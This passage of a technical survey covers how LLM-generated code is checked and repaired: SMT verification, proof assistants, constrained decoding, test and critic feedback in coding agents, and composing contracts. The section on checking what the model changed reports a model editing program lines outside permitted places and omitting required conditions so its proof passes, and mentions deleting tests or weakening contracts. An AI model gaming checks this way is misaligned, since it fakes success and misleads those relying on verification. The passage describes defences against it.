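A wrong invariant can't make the verifier accept wrong code, since the verifier has to prove the invariant too. Writing invariants is therefore a good task for a language model, which can propose as many as time and compute allow without raising the false acceptance rate. A wrong contract can still lead the verifier to accept wrong code, because the verifier checks the code against the contract but doesn't check that the contract is what the user intended.

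### What a timeout means

The solver may also run out of time, leaving the obligation neither proved nor refuted. Contracts often contain statements about every minute or every element of a list, and each such statement covers infinitely many cases. The solver has to choose which cases to use, and it may never finish if it misses the one it needs or generates too many useless ones.

The formulas are also much larger than the example above. Shah and colleagues show a simplified query for one obligation of a short function that finds an upper bound for a list. The simplified query is under 30 lines long, but the original has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard data types.

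According to *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026), a timeout often does not show which obligation needs more help, but dividing the proof into parts can locate it. The missing fact may look trivial to a person. In an example from *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025), Dafny can compare the sizes of a set and a smaller set inside it only after the programmer asserts that no element of the smaller set lies outside the larger one.

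Small edits can cause timeouts as well. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) measured solver times on 60,000 query variants and found significant instability, including between logically equivalent versions. Earlier work cited in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) identifies irrelevant material in the query as one cause. Small units with short contracts reduce that material, so they can help the solver for much the same reason they can help the language model.

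The loop that generates and checks units needs to treat a timeout differently from a counterexample. A counterexample shows that the code, the invariant or the contract is wrong. After a timeout, the code may still be correct, and a harness that treats the timeout as an ordinary rejection may lead the model to rewrite correct code. Adding an assertion or splitting the unit may work better.

Formal verification can take considerable work. *Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain* (2021) describes a project that used Dafny to verify a central component of the Ethereum network. The project took 16 person-months, about 10 of them for specifications and proofs. The engineers also found that adding one harmless-looking line to a proof could greatly increase or reduce the verification time.

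Calling a program "verified" also assumes that the verifier and its solver have no relevant bugs. Z3 and cvc5, the main solvers for this purpose, have about 519,000 and 358,000 lines of code, and researchers have found bugs in such solvers. Sundance, a solver by Shah and colleagues, has about 13,600 lines and backs every "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof that a separate program can check. On Verus queries set aside for testing, it solved 90.2% within a minute. Z3 solved 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs, but the queries favour Z3 because they come from projects already verified with it.

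### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), the programmer or model writes the proof itself, usually as a series of commands. After each command, the system shows the goals that remain. A proof of the faulty merge function would reach a point like this:

```
a <= s,   s <= b,   s < e        known
a <= t,   t < b                  known
t < e                            still to prove
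```

The known facts don't imply the goal, as t = 5 and e = 3 show, so no valid proof exists. But the system reports only that the goal is open. It would display the same thing if the goal were true but needed a cleverer argument, so telling the two cases apart may require a test or an SMT solver. An open goal does show exactly where the proof stopped, which a timeout may not.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. Complicated or faulty commands for building a proof, including those written by a language model, cannot make the kernel accept a false statement. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms for Dafny, Verus and Lean, found that models did best in Dafny, whose solver fills in many steps automatically. But a Dafny user has to trust far more code than Lean's kernel. Lean also lets users continue a proof by hand where an automatic solver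 would fail.

### Blocking bad tokens while the model writes

All of these checkers can run on a complete unit, and some can also run while the model is still writing it. In constrained decoding, a checker tests each token before the decoder adds it to the text. If no valid program can begin with the text so far plus that token, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and samples another.

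An ordinary type checker can't check code as a model writes it because it would reject almost any unfinished program. Mündler and colleagues built a checker that determines whether a partial TypeScript program can still become well typed. In one of their examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The checker searches for operations that convert a number to text and finds `.toString()`. It therefore allows a dot and blocks the comma that would end the argument.

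They tested the method on HumanEval and MBPP with six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, the number of programs that didn't compile fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Perfect enforcement of syntax alone would have reduced it by only 9% and 5%. Correctness improved much less. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

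However, the setup behind these figures favoured the checker. The checker didn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without it and applied it only to the rest. Valid programs that the checker would have blocked therefore didn't lower its results.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same checker to every program, using the same six models. Correctness fell in nearly all cases. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval problems with the checker and 82.3% without it. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of a sample of 4,231 programs that a smaller model had written and that compiled normally.

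Many of the blocked programs call a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows. In one example, the model would have called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The checker allowed only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

A false rejection does more harm during constrained decoding than after a unit is finished, when it mostly wastes time. The decoder forces the model to continue from the same text with a less likely token, and the rest of the program builds on that token. Constrained decoding also conflicts with systems like FunCoder that write a function before the helpers it calls, unless the checker has the helpers' headers.

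The idea works better with a complete checker, one that never blocks valid text. Biagiola and colleagues built one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. It improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, performance fell by up to 97%. Even a complete type checker would miss the merge bug, because both end times have the right type.

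### Verifying partial programs in a search tree

Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, in *VerMCTS*, used a stronger checker but ran it less often. Their 2024 system builds a tree of partial programs in Dafny or Coq. The root is the task description, and each branch adds a piece of code. The search repeats three steps:

1. It selects a partial program, balancing those that have scored well against those it has rarely tried.
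2. The model extends this program until the verifier can judge the new piece, typically at the end of a function in Dafny or of a command in Coq.
3. If the verifier accepts the piece, the search adds it to the tree with a score of +1. If not, it discards the piece and gives the program it came from a score of −1. In both cases, it passes the score up to the earlier nodes.

At every node, the search can also sample another continuation instead of going deeper, so a bad first attempt doesn't block that part of the tree. In the meeting-room example, a verified sort unit would stay in the tree while the model tried several versions of the merge unit. The verifier would reject the faulty version before the model wrote the free-slots unit.

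Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume that no continuation can fix a piece that fails, so discarding it loses nothing. The scores are optimistic, however, because a piece that passes may still lead to a dead end, for instance if a definition makes the later proof impossible. The ideal checker in the proof by Botta and colleagues would detect this, whereas VerMCTS detects it only when later pieces keep failing and the search moves elsewhere in the tree.

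The evaluation of VerMCTS used 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq. One problem asked for a search tree, an insertion function and proofs of two properties of insertion. To compare methods fairly, the evaluation counted the tokens each one generated instead of the number of attempts. With 5,000 tokens per problem, VerMCTS had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than repeated sampling of whole programs. In Dafny its success rate was about four times as high, and in Coq whole-program sampling solved nothing.

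A tree search that ran the verifier only on complete programs came second. Part of the gain therefore came from keeping earlier pieces and part from checking them early, as the formulas for checks after each unit predict. The evidence is limited to 15 problems and one older model, Phind-CodeLlama-34B, which was trained on little Dafny or Coq. Every method failed on one Dafny problem and three Coq problems within the limit of 5,000 tokens. Current models would probably gain less on programs this short.

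### Adding and removing checkers in coding agents

The coding agent *SWE-agent* (2024) had a linter built into its editing command. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the system discarded the edit, showed the model the error and asked it to try again. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 18.0% of 300 real bugs with the linter and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine bugs. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the first edit had failed. Some of that drop probably occurred because harder edits are more likely to fail the first time.

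Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, compared two checkers in an agent at Meta. The agent, which used Llama models, had to repair 123 real test failures:

| Feedback available to the agent | Failures repaired | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 11.8 |

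Tests helped more than static analysis, and the results for tests alone and for both together differed by only two repairs. But the agent could run the same tests that decided whether a repair counted as successful, and few developers have such a perfect checker for new code.

Newer agents that have to choose their own tests gain much less from running them. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bugs from the SWE-bench collections and, in one condition, told them not to run tests and left out the software that the projects needed. On average, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 fixed 1.25 percentage points fewer bugs than with unlimited testing. With 100 bugs per comparison, the study could easily miss a true difference of a few points. In a stricter version, where the researchers blocked the test commands, Claude Code fixed 63 of 100 bugs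 instead of 67.

Two findings help explain this result. The agents needed only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, so tests often had nothing to correct. In 81% to 100% of the cases where the agents failed, their final code had passed the tests they chose to run. We can therefore infer little from this result about better tests or about programs with many units.

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the tests. One agent wrote a test from the bug report without seeing the proposed fix, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original, faulty code. A second agent could then revise its fix up to five times but couldn't change the test. For comparison, some runs used tests from the hidden set that determined the final score.

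| Agent writing the fix | No test | Test by Qwen3.5-35B | Test by GPT-5.6 | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.5% | not tried | 85.7% | 89.7% |

Qwen's own tests made its results worse. Only 22% of them both failed on the faulty code and passed on the human developers' fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's tests. Because the agent revised an existing fix, a wrong test could lead it to break code that already worked.

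On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, tests written by GPT-5.6 raised its score by only 0.7 points, while hidden tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of the required behaviour, since fixes in this collection must pass about 14 new tests on average, compared with 3 in the easier collection.

The largest recent gains come from a checker with information the model didn't have. In Wynter's experiment, agents reviewed code changes with planted defects, either alone or with reports from a commercial checker that had the projects' rules. The reports gave the location of each problem and what a repair had to achieve. With the reports, the share of runs that ended with a working repair rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

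Wynter's company sells the checker and Wynter's team chose the defects, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other projects. The differences between types of defect are more informative. When the problem was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with calls to the old name, agents without the checker repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the defect broke a rule about how the project's parts may depend on each other or what a change must include, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the checker's reports and 35 to 45 with them.

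## Feedback between steps and how models repair code

When a checker rejects a unit, the harness has to decide what to tell the model. For the faulty merge unit, which ends a merged booking when the second booking ends, it could send at least six kinds of report:

| Feedback | Report on the merge bug | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The unit is wrong. | Which requirement fails, on what input, and why |
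| Error message | The postcondition `covered(result) = covered(bookings)` does not hold. | An input that breaks it, and the faulty line |
| Counterexample | For (540, 720) and (600, 660), the unit returns (540, 660). | The faulty line |
| Execution trace | After the first booking the result is (540, 720). After the second it is (540, 660). | What the second step should have done |
| Open proof goal | Given a ≤ t < b, it remains to show that t < e. | Whether the goal is false or only hard to prove |
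| Critique by a second model | The code should keep the later of the two end times. | Whether the critique is right |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most information. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit. A trace contains the counterexample and the intermediate steps, while a proof goal covers every input at once. The critique is closest to a finished repair, but it may be wrong because a model writes it, unlike the other reports in the table.

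### Repair or a fresh attempt

The alternative to any repair is to discard the code and sample a new version, so feedback is worth sending only if it does better than that for the same money. Let h be the chance that a round of repair succeeds and q the chance that a fresh version does, and let c_h and c_q be their costs. As a rule of thumb, repair is the better choice when

h / c_h > q / c_q.

q should be the model's success rate on units it has already failed once, which can be far below its average. Suppose a model writes half of its units correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its first versions are right half the time. But nine out of ten failures come from the harder half, so a second fresh version succeeds only 18% of the time. If a repair takes twice the resources of a fresh version, it is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 36% of the time.

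*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) is the best-known early test of whether models do better by repairing code or by drawing more samples with the same compute. Models up to GPT-4 were given the failed tests and asked to explain the fault, then repair the code. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. Weak explanations limited these gains, since repair worked much better when a stronger model or a person explained the fault.

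The result was clearer for proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a formal specification. In one experiment, the model had to prove that a given program met its specification. Six models made up to 64 attempts at each proof, either independently or by revising the last attempt using Lean's error messages. Revision reliably did better for the same number of attempts, and the best success rate after 64 rounds was 20.1%. The two methods used only roughly equal compute, since a revision request is longer because it also includes the old proof and the error messages.

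The rule of thumb suggests why repair works better for proofs. No general-purpose model proved more than 4.9% of the tasks in a single attempt, so q was tiny and even unreliable repairs could succeed more often than new attempts. GPT-4 could often write a short Python function correctly on the second try, so repairs had to succeed much more often to be worthwhile. Lean's messages also show where a proof fails, so the model can keep the part before that point.

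VERINA's scores are out of date. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) reports that agents working with Lean prove nearly all of the tasks whose specification and code are correct. The agents also found errors in some of the other tasks, and in several cases proposed a fix and proved the corrected statement. These results come from whole agents, though, so they don't separate the effect of feedback from that of better models.

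A newer experiment separates the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts somewhat better. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, had models write loop invariants for 460 small C programs, with five runs per program. GPT-4.1's first proposal was right in 55% of runs. If every program had been equally hard, at least one of the five first proposals would have been right for 98% of the programs. The actual figure was only 66%, because the model kept failing on the same programs. With feedback after each failure, 93% of single runs succeeded, though these runs used more model calls. But of the 445 programs that GPT-4.1 eventually solved, 140 were ones where all five first proposals had been wrong, and it's doubtful that a few more samples would have solved most of them.

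### Correction without an outside signal

A simpler approach is to have the model review its own answer without a checker. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that, without outside information, models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way, and their accuracy sometimes fell.

The title is no longer literally true. Reasoning models find and correct many of their own mistakes before they answer, which is why they can do much longer calculations in a single turn. The claim still seems to hold for errors that come from misunderstanding the task. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, most of the coding agents' failed repairs had passed the tests that the agents themselves chose to run, so the agents had checked their own work and missed the errors.

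The outcome also depends on the model. In ExecCritic, GPT-5.6 fixed more bugs when it used tests it had written itself, but Qwen3.5-35B fixed fewer. The system ran the tests in both cases, so both models got some outside feedback. But the content of that feedback depended on the tests, and only the stronger model wrote tests good enough to help.

### More detail is not always better

The order of the table suggests that a trace should help more than a verdict alone. *From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of feedback on HumanEval functions that three open models had got wrong, about 40 per model. Each method had up to ten rounds.

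| Feedback | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeQwen1.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the code is wrong | 23.7% | 38.5% | 52.5% |
| Test results | 26.3% | 33.3% | 42.5% |
| Recorded values of variables (best of three versions) | 31.6% | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| The model's own line-by-line explanation of the code | 44.7% | 48.7% | 57.5% |

For two of the three models, the bare verdict led to more repairs than the trace did. On the MBPP collection, the trace led to more repairs for two of the three, so it seems to give no dependable advantage. The model's own explanation, shown in the last row, helped all three models more than the trace did, even though it adds no facts about what the code did. These models wrote little reasoning unless asked, so requesting an explanation may have helped mainly by making them work through the code. Current reasoning models do that anyway and would probably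 gain less.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much to tell a model whose loop invariant has failed. Li and colleagues consider a bare verdict too weak, and their system, LORIS, adds detail. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, left detail out of the feedback in their system, VerIbMC. They found that adding the verifier's raw counterexamples to the prompt did not improve the results and often made them worse, particularly for smaller models, but they give no figures for this comparison.

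LORIS works on the model's reasoning. In one example, a variable `a` starts at 0 and goes up or down by one in each of m rounds, which `j` counts from 1. The task is to prove that `a` ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that `a` always lies between −(j−1) and j−1, but it left out that `j` never exceeds m + 1. When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced its bound on `a` with the statement it was supposed to prove. That statement does not work as an invariant, because if `a` equals m before a round, it may equal m + 1 afterwards.

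LORIS instead takes the following steps:

1. It asks the model for a written proof of the condition that failed.
2. A second model session translates each step of the proof into a logical implication.
3. An SMT solver checks the implications one at a time.
4. The model receives the first session's faulty step, with the reason it fails, and proposes new invariants.

In the example, the model wrote that the loop ends with j > m, so j must equal m + 1. The solver rejected this implication because j could be larger. After receiving feedback on which step was wrong, the model added the missing bound and changed nothing else.

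With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on the 460 programs. LaM4Inv, an older tool that returns counterexamples, succeeded in 84.6%. LORIS used about twice as many input tokens and four times as many output tokens per success, although both tools had the same overall limits. The tools also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the type of feedback caused the difference.

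VerIbMC gives the model a summary of what the verifier has already decided. It splits each proposed invariant into its parts, has the verifier classify every part as proved, disproved or unknown, and puts the three lists into the next prompt. This can save a round altogether. Consider a loop that starts with x = 1 and an arbitrary y, and repeats "set y to 10 − x, then add 1 to x" while x is at most 10. The task is to prove that y ends below 10. The model proposed

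```
y == 0 && (x == 1 || y + x == 11)
```

The proposal as a whole fails because y can start at any value. But the part in brackets is a valid invariant, and it implies that y is at most 0 when the loop ends, because x is then at least 11. VerIbMC kept that part and completed the proof without calling the model again.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. VerIbMC's prompt already listed the disproved parts, so a counterexample mostly repeated known information at greater length, and Pirzada and colleagues suspect that the extra length hurt the results. LORIS also avoids sending raw program states by turning the failure into one sentence about one mistake. Both systems therefore do some of the diagnosis before prompting the model.

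Counterexamples to an invariant are also harder to interpret than failed tests. A failed test shows something the program actually does, but a solver checking an invariant may start from a state the program never reaches, like the unsorted bookings that made the correct merge function fail its check when its invariant was too weak. A model that mistakes such a state for a bug may change correct code. This could explain why smaller models suffered more, but neither study tested it.

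A short counterexample from a real run can help a model correct its mistake. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RAINFALL, a tool that has a model prove that a loop ends. The model must supply a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. For one loop, it proposed two quantities, −y and x − 2, to be used one after the other. The verifier returned a run starting from x = 1 and y = 1, in which both quantities were already negative while the loop was still running. Given this run, the model changed x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeded.

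A sensible report for the merge unit therefore contains the smallest failing input, the actual and expected results, and perhaps the one step where the covered minutes change. A full trace of a day with forty bookings contains the same fault but gives the model much more to read.

### Repairing from the bottom up

A harness can also narrow the feedback by dividing the code that failed. MGDebugger, the system that Shi and colleagues built, takes a function that has failed its tests and has the model split it into a tree of smaller functions. It starts with those that call no others:

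1. The model works out, from the tests of the whole function, what this small function should receive and return.
2. The system runs the small function on these inputs.
3. If a result is wrong, the model steps through the code on paper, writing down how each important variable changes, and then corrects the function.
4. The system puts the corrected version into the tree and moves up to the callers.

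If one long function parsed, sorted and merged the bookings, MGDebugger would test the merging part separately, with its own inputs and expected outputs. A mistake in handling the nested booking could then show up in that test instead of somewhere in the final report.

On the same HumanEval failures as in the table above, MGDebugger repaired 76.3%, 64.1% and 77.5% for the three models. The best other method for each model repaired 60.5%, 48.7% and 57.5%. Without the division into smaller functions, MGDebugger repaired 20 of DeepSeek-Coder's 38 failed functions instead of 29, the largest loss from removing any one component. Its lead over other methods was smaller with stronger models. GPT-4o's score on all HumanEval problems rose from 90.2% to 96.3% with MGDebugger and to 94.5% with Reflexion, which has the model write notes on its failures. The difference between the two methods was three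 problems.

MGDebugger also had the advantage of using more computation per round. Shi and colleagues allowed every method ten rounds, but each MGDebugger round is a complete pass through the tree, with new tests and a simulated run for each small function that needs one. They did not compare it with sampling new programs using the same number of tokens.

In a manual check of 38 functions, all the divided versions behaved like the originals, and 291 of the 312 generated tests were correct. But the tests detected only 9.2% of the small faults planted to measure their strength, so a small function that passed could easily still be wrong. The benefit probably came more from having the model work on a few lines at a time than from reliable checks on the parts.

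The model's simulated runs gave the right values at 389 of 413 points. Replacing them with real recorded values made the results worse, but how much worse is unclear because Shi and colleagues' figures conflict. The accuracy they report for this version implies 26 repairs out of 38, while their stated repair rate implies 18. On either figure, the true values helped less than the model's own mostly correct account, which fits the pattern in the table.

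The method also worked on bugs written by people. Using GPT-3.5, MGDebugger fixed 129 of 255 faults from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. ChatRepair, the best of the six other systems, fixed 114. Every system was given the exact location of each fault and could submit up to 200 patches.

### When to stop repairing

Most successful repairs happen in the first few rounds. In VerIbMC, 65.1% of the solved problems needed one round, 85.1% needed at most five and 88% at most ten. The gain therefore averaged about 5 percentage points per round in rounds two to five and about 0.6 in rounds six to ten. The slowest success took 171 rounds. MGDebugger showed the same pattern on 164 functions with planted bugs, repairing more than 95% within five rounds and 97.6% within ten.

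Falling returns don't prove that the model is stuck, since fresh sampling would show them too. In the earlier example with easy and hard units, the first version succeeds on 50% of units, a second fresh version on 18% of those remaining, and a third on 11% of those still left, because most of the easy units have already passed. To decide between repair and a restart, a developer has to compare both on units that have failed the same number of times. The falling returns reported above were measured only for continued repair, so they don't provide that comparison.

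How a repair fails is more informative than the number of rounds. Li and colleagues found two common patterns among the programs that LORIS could not solve. In one program, the model's argument assumed that a variable could become negative, although the only line that would make it negative could never run. The feedback corrected individual steps of the argument, and the model kept refining its treatment of that impossible case. In another, when an invariant failed, the model either weakened it until it held but no longer proved anything, or deleted it.

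Both patterns suggest a restart, because the approach is wrong and the feedback only addresses details. A harness can look for two signs of them: the same requirement keeps failing after several different edits, or each new version guarantees less than the last. In a unit with a fixed contract, the second sign would be a repair that passes the new test but breaks an old one.

A restart can keep information from earlier attempts. RAINFALL begins a new exchange in every round and includes only the original instructions, the latest failed program and the diagnosis. VerIbMC carries forward its three lists. For ordinary code, the equivalent is to drop the conversation and the faulty function but keep every counterexample as a test. The tests then catch repeated mistakes, and the old code is no longer in the context to draw the model back to the same approach. Given the success rates above, about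 five rounds of repair before such a restart seems a reasonable default until a project has its own figures to adjust it.

### A second model as reviewer

Symbolic checkers can't catch a fault if nobody has written down the requirement it violates. For example, if a contract doesn't specify whether back-to-back bookings should be merged, no checker can test that behavior, but a second model given the user's request may detect the omission. If the second model starts with a fresh context, it also works without the reasoning that led the first model to its mistake.

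A second model's verdict is much less reliable than a tool's, and a system can use it either to block code or as advice. If the verdict can block code, it blocks correct code too, which is how a second model lowered the share of bugs fixed in Iyengar's experiment. If it is only advice, a mistaken comment wastes a round but can't get wrong code past the symbolic checker. LORIS relies on this. Li and colleagues inspected 108 of the translated proof steps and found that 18 were wrong, so some of the feedback must have been wrong as well. But the verifier still checked every invariant, so these errors could waste time without letting a false proof through.

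The first version of *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) used a theorem and an experiment to argue for replacing a single code reviewer with several specialists. The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something, here whether the code has a bug. If the reviewers' findings are independent once it is known whether there is a bug, several informative reviewers together provide more information than any one of them. But a system still has to turn the findings into a decision, and if it rejects code whenever any reviewer objects, adding reviewers catches more bugs but also blocks more correct code.

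In the experiment, four "agents" used fixed patterns and rules, without a language model, to look for faults in correctness, security, performance and style. Rajan reported that accuracy rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with all four. However, 32.8% is the average for the four agents run separately, and three of them ignored most kinds of bug. The correctness agent alone scored 75.9%, which is higher than the score for all four together by only one sample out of 29.

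On a larger set of 99 samples, the team caught 76.1% of the buggy programs and rejected half of the correct ones. In the terms used earlier, α is 0.24 and β is 0.5, so passing this check only about doubles the odds that a program is right. The team's overall accuracy was 68.7%, which is lower than the 71.7% it would have reached by rejecting every program, since 71 of the 99 samples had bugs.

Rajan has since retitled the paper *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* and calls it a re-evaluation based on running the code. Even in the original results, the best pair of agents, correctness and performance, scored 79.3% on the 29 samples, two samples better than all four agents together. A developer considering a team of reviewers should therefore first compare the full team with its best members alone, on code whose correctness is known.

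*Adversarial Review* (2026) uses one agent to review the code and a critic to check that review before the main agent changes anything. This targets an important problem, since a false objection to working code can lead the main agent to break it. However, the critic is also a model and may make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

### Checking what the model changed

A model can also make a check pass by changing something other than the code it was supposed to repair. In RAINFALL, the model returns the whole program with the proof written into it. To guard against unwanted changes, the instructions allow edits in only four marked places: where the program declares the variables that hold the ranking function, saves them, updates them, and states what must be true of them.

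Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes changed other lines anyway. In one loop, it replaced the statement x = x − y with x = x − 1 and gave x as the ranking function. The proof was valid for the new program, where x falls by one in each pass, but not for the original, where x rises as long as y is negative. A verifier that checked only the returned program would have accepted it.

RAINFALL therefore removes everything the model was allowed to add and compares the syntax tree of what is left with that of the original. If they differ, it reports the altered statement to the model instead of running the verifier. It also ensures that the added expressions can't change the program's variables.

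RAINFALL also checks that no statement that needs proving is missing, because the model sometimes left one out. In one case the model used two quantities in turn but never required the second to fall, so a version of the loop that runs forever would have satisfied everything it had written. With all these checks in place, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate.

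The loop for the meeting-room program needs the same precautions. When the merge unit fails on a nested booking, the model could make the merge check pass without fixing the unit by removing that test, weakening the postcondition or having the parse unit reject nested bookings. The harness can prevent this by making the tests and contracts read-only for the model and rejecting any repair that changes a file outside the unit being repaired.

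## Joining checked units into a correct whole

A verifier can check whether the contracts of a program's units fit together without looking at the code inside the units.

### The rule of composition

Verifiers such as Dafny check one function at a time. When a function calls another, the verifier takes two steps:

1. It proves that the precondition of the called function holds at that point.
2. It then assumes the called function's postcondition and nothing else about its result.

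The verifier proves separately that the called function's code meets its contract. A developer can therefore replace that code without re-verifying the callers, as long as the contract stays the same.

Logicians write {P} C {Q} to mean that if P holds before code C runs, Q holds when C finishes. Given {P1} C1 {Q1} and {P2} C2 {Q2}, a verifier can conclude {P1} C1; C2 {Q2} if Q1 implies P2.

Without parsing and formatting, the meeting-room program looks like this:

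```
report(bookings, opens, closes) -> slots
  requires  every (s, e) in bookings has s < e
            opens < closes
  ensures   separate(slots)
            covered(slots) = {opens, ..., closes - 1} minus covered(bookings)

  ordered = sort(bookings)
  merged  = merge(ordered)
  slots   = free_slots(merged, opens, closes)
```

| Point in the program | What the verifier has to prove | Why it holds |
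|---|---|---|
| Call to `merge` | The pairs are in order, and each start comes before its end | `sort` returns the same pairs in order |
| Call to `free_slots` | `separate(merged)` | `merge` guarantees it |
| Call to `free_slots` | `opens < closes` | `report` requires it |
| End of `report` | The slots are separate and cover exactly the opening minutes outside all bookings | `free_slots` guarantees this for the merged pairs, which cover the same minutes as the bookings |

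Suppose the merge contract loses the clause `separate(result)`. The merge unit still passes because its contract now requires less, and the free-slots unit passes because its contract hasn't changed. But the proof of `report` fails at the call to `free_slots`. The remaining clause guarantees only that the merged list covers the right minutes, so for bookings from 09:00 to 10:30 and from 10:00 to 11:15, the solver can choose the list [(600, 675), (540, 630)], whose intervals are out of order and overlap. The merge code never returns such a list, but the verifier can't use that fact because the contract doesn't state it.

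Losing the clause about covered minutes instead causes a failure at the end of `report`. A merge unit that always returned an empty list would satisfy the remaining clause, and the program would then list the room as free all day.

When `separate(result)` is missing from the merge contract, the error message points to the call in `report`, although the best repair is to add the missing condition to the contract. The model could instead change `free_slots` to accept overlapping pairs, but that unit would then have to repeat the merging. The earlier advice to make contracts read-only would prevent the better repair. A reasonable exception is to let the model strengthen a postcondition if the verifier confirms that the new version implies the old one and that the unit's code still meets it. Callers that relied on the old postcondition then remain correct.

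Because the proof of `report` uses only contracts, the verifier can check it before the model has written any of the three units. This catches a missing clause while it is still easy to fix. But a successful proof doesn't show that the units can be written. If the merge contract also required the result to have fewer pairs than the input, the proof would still succeed, but no code could meet the contract for a single booking.

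Functions that call themselves or each other also need a check that they terminate. Without it, a function that only calls itself with the same input would satisfy any postcondition, because it never returns a result that could violate one. Dafny therefore requires a ranking function for these calls, like the ones that RAINFALL has a model write for loops.

Hiding the code of other units can help the solver, as short contracts do. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) recommends moving key concepts into self-contained definitions and lemmas and revealing the definitions only when a proof needs them.

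### DafnyCOMP: restoring missing contracts

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contained 300 Dafny programs of two to five functions, each function passing its output to the next. The researchers removed the contracts, including the clauses showing that recursive calls end. Thirteen models then had to restore them so that Dafny would accept the whole program.

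With eight attempts per program, the models nearly always produced valid syntax, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the verifier on only 7% of the programs. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on 3.3%, GPT-4o succeeded on one program, and three models succeeded on none. The individual scores average about 1.3%, although the paper reports an average of 3.69%.

The version Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference has 400 programs. The additional 100 have more varied structures, in which a function may use the results of several others. On the 300 chains, the best model verified 2% with eight attempts, and most models verified less than 1%.

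Both versions contrast these results with success rates above 58% on earlier benchmarks of single functions. Part of the drop arises because every function in a program must be verified. If a model verified each function 58% of the time, independently of the others, it would verify about 17% of programs with 3.2 functions, the average in the first version. The functions are also harder, because the researchers selected ones with complicated control flow. The typical program needs seven loop invariants, compared with about two in DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks. DafnyBench also leaves the contracts in place and removes only the invariants and assertions, so it doesn't test whether a model can write contracts.

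To find out why the models failed, Xu and colleagues classified 900 failures:

- **Missing or weak contract clauses (39.2%).** In one example, a function adds up the digits of a number, but its contract doesn't guarantee that the sum is at least zero. The next function requires a non-negative input, so the verifier rejects the program even though both functions work.
- **Annotations that don't match the code (21.7%).** One model added the assertion that 0 is at least 1.
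- **Faulty inductive arguments (14.1%).** These include invariants that the loop doesn't preserve and recursive functions with no proof that they end.
- **Other failures (25%).** These include syntax errors and timeouts.

Only the first group of errors clearly involves composition. The others can occur just as easily in a single function, so they don't show that models have trouble joining functions.

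The models also made each of their eight attempts independently, without feedback from Dafny's error messages. DafnyCOMP therefore tests whether a model can write all the contracts in one pass, with a check only at the end. With a feedback loop, a model could have seen that a precondition wasn't proved and tried a stronger postcondition.

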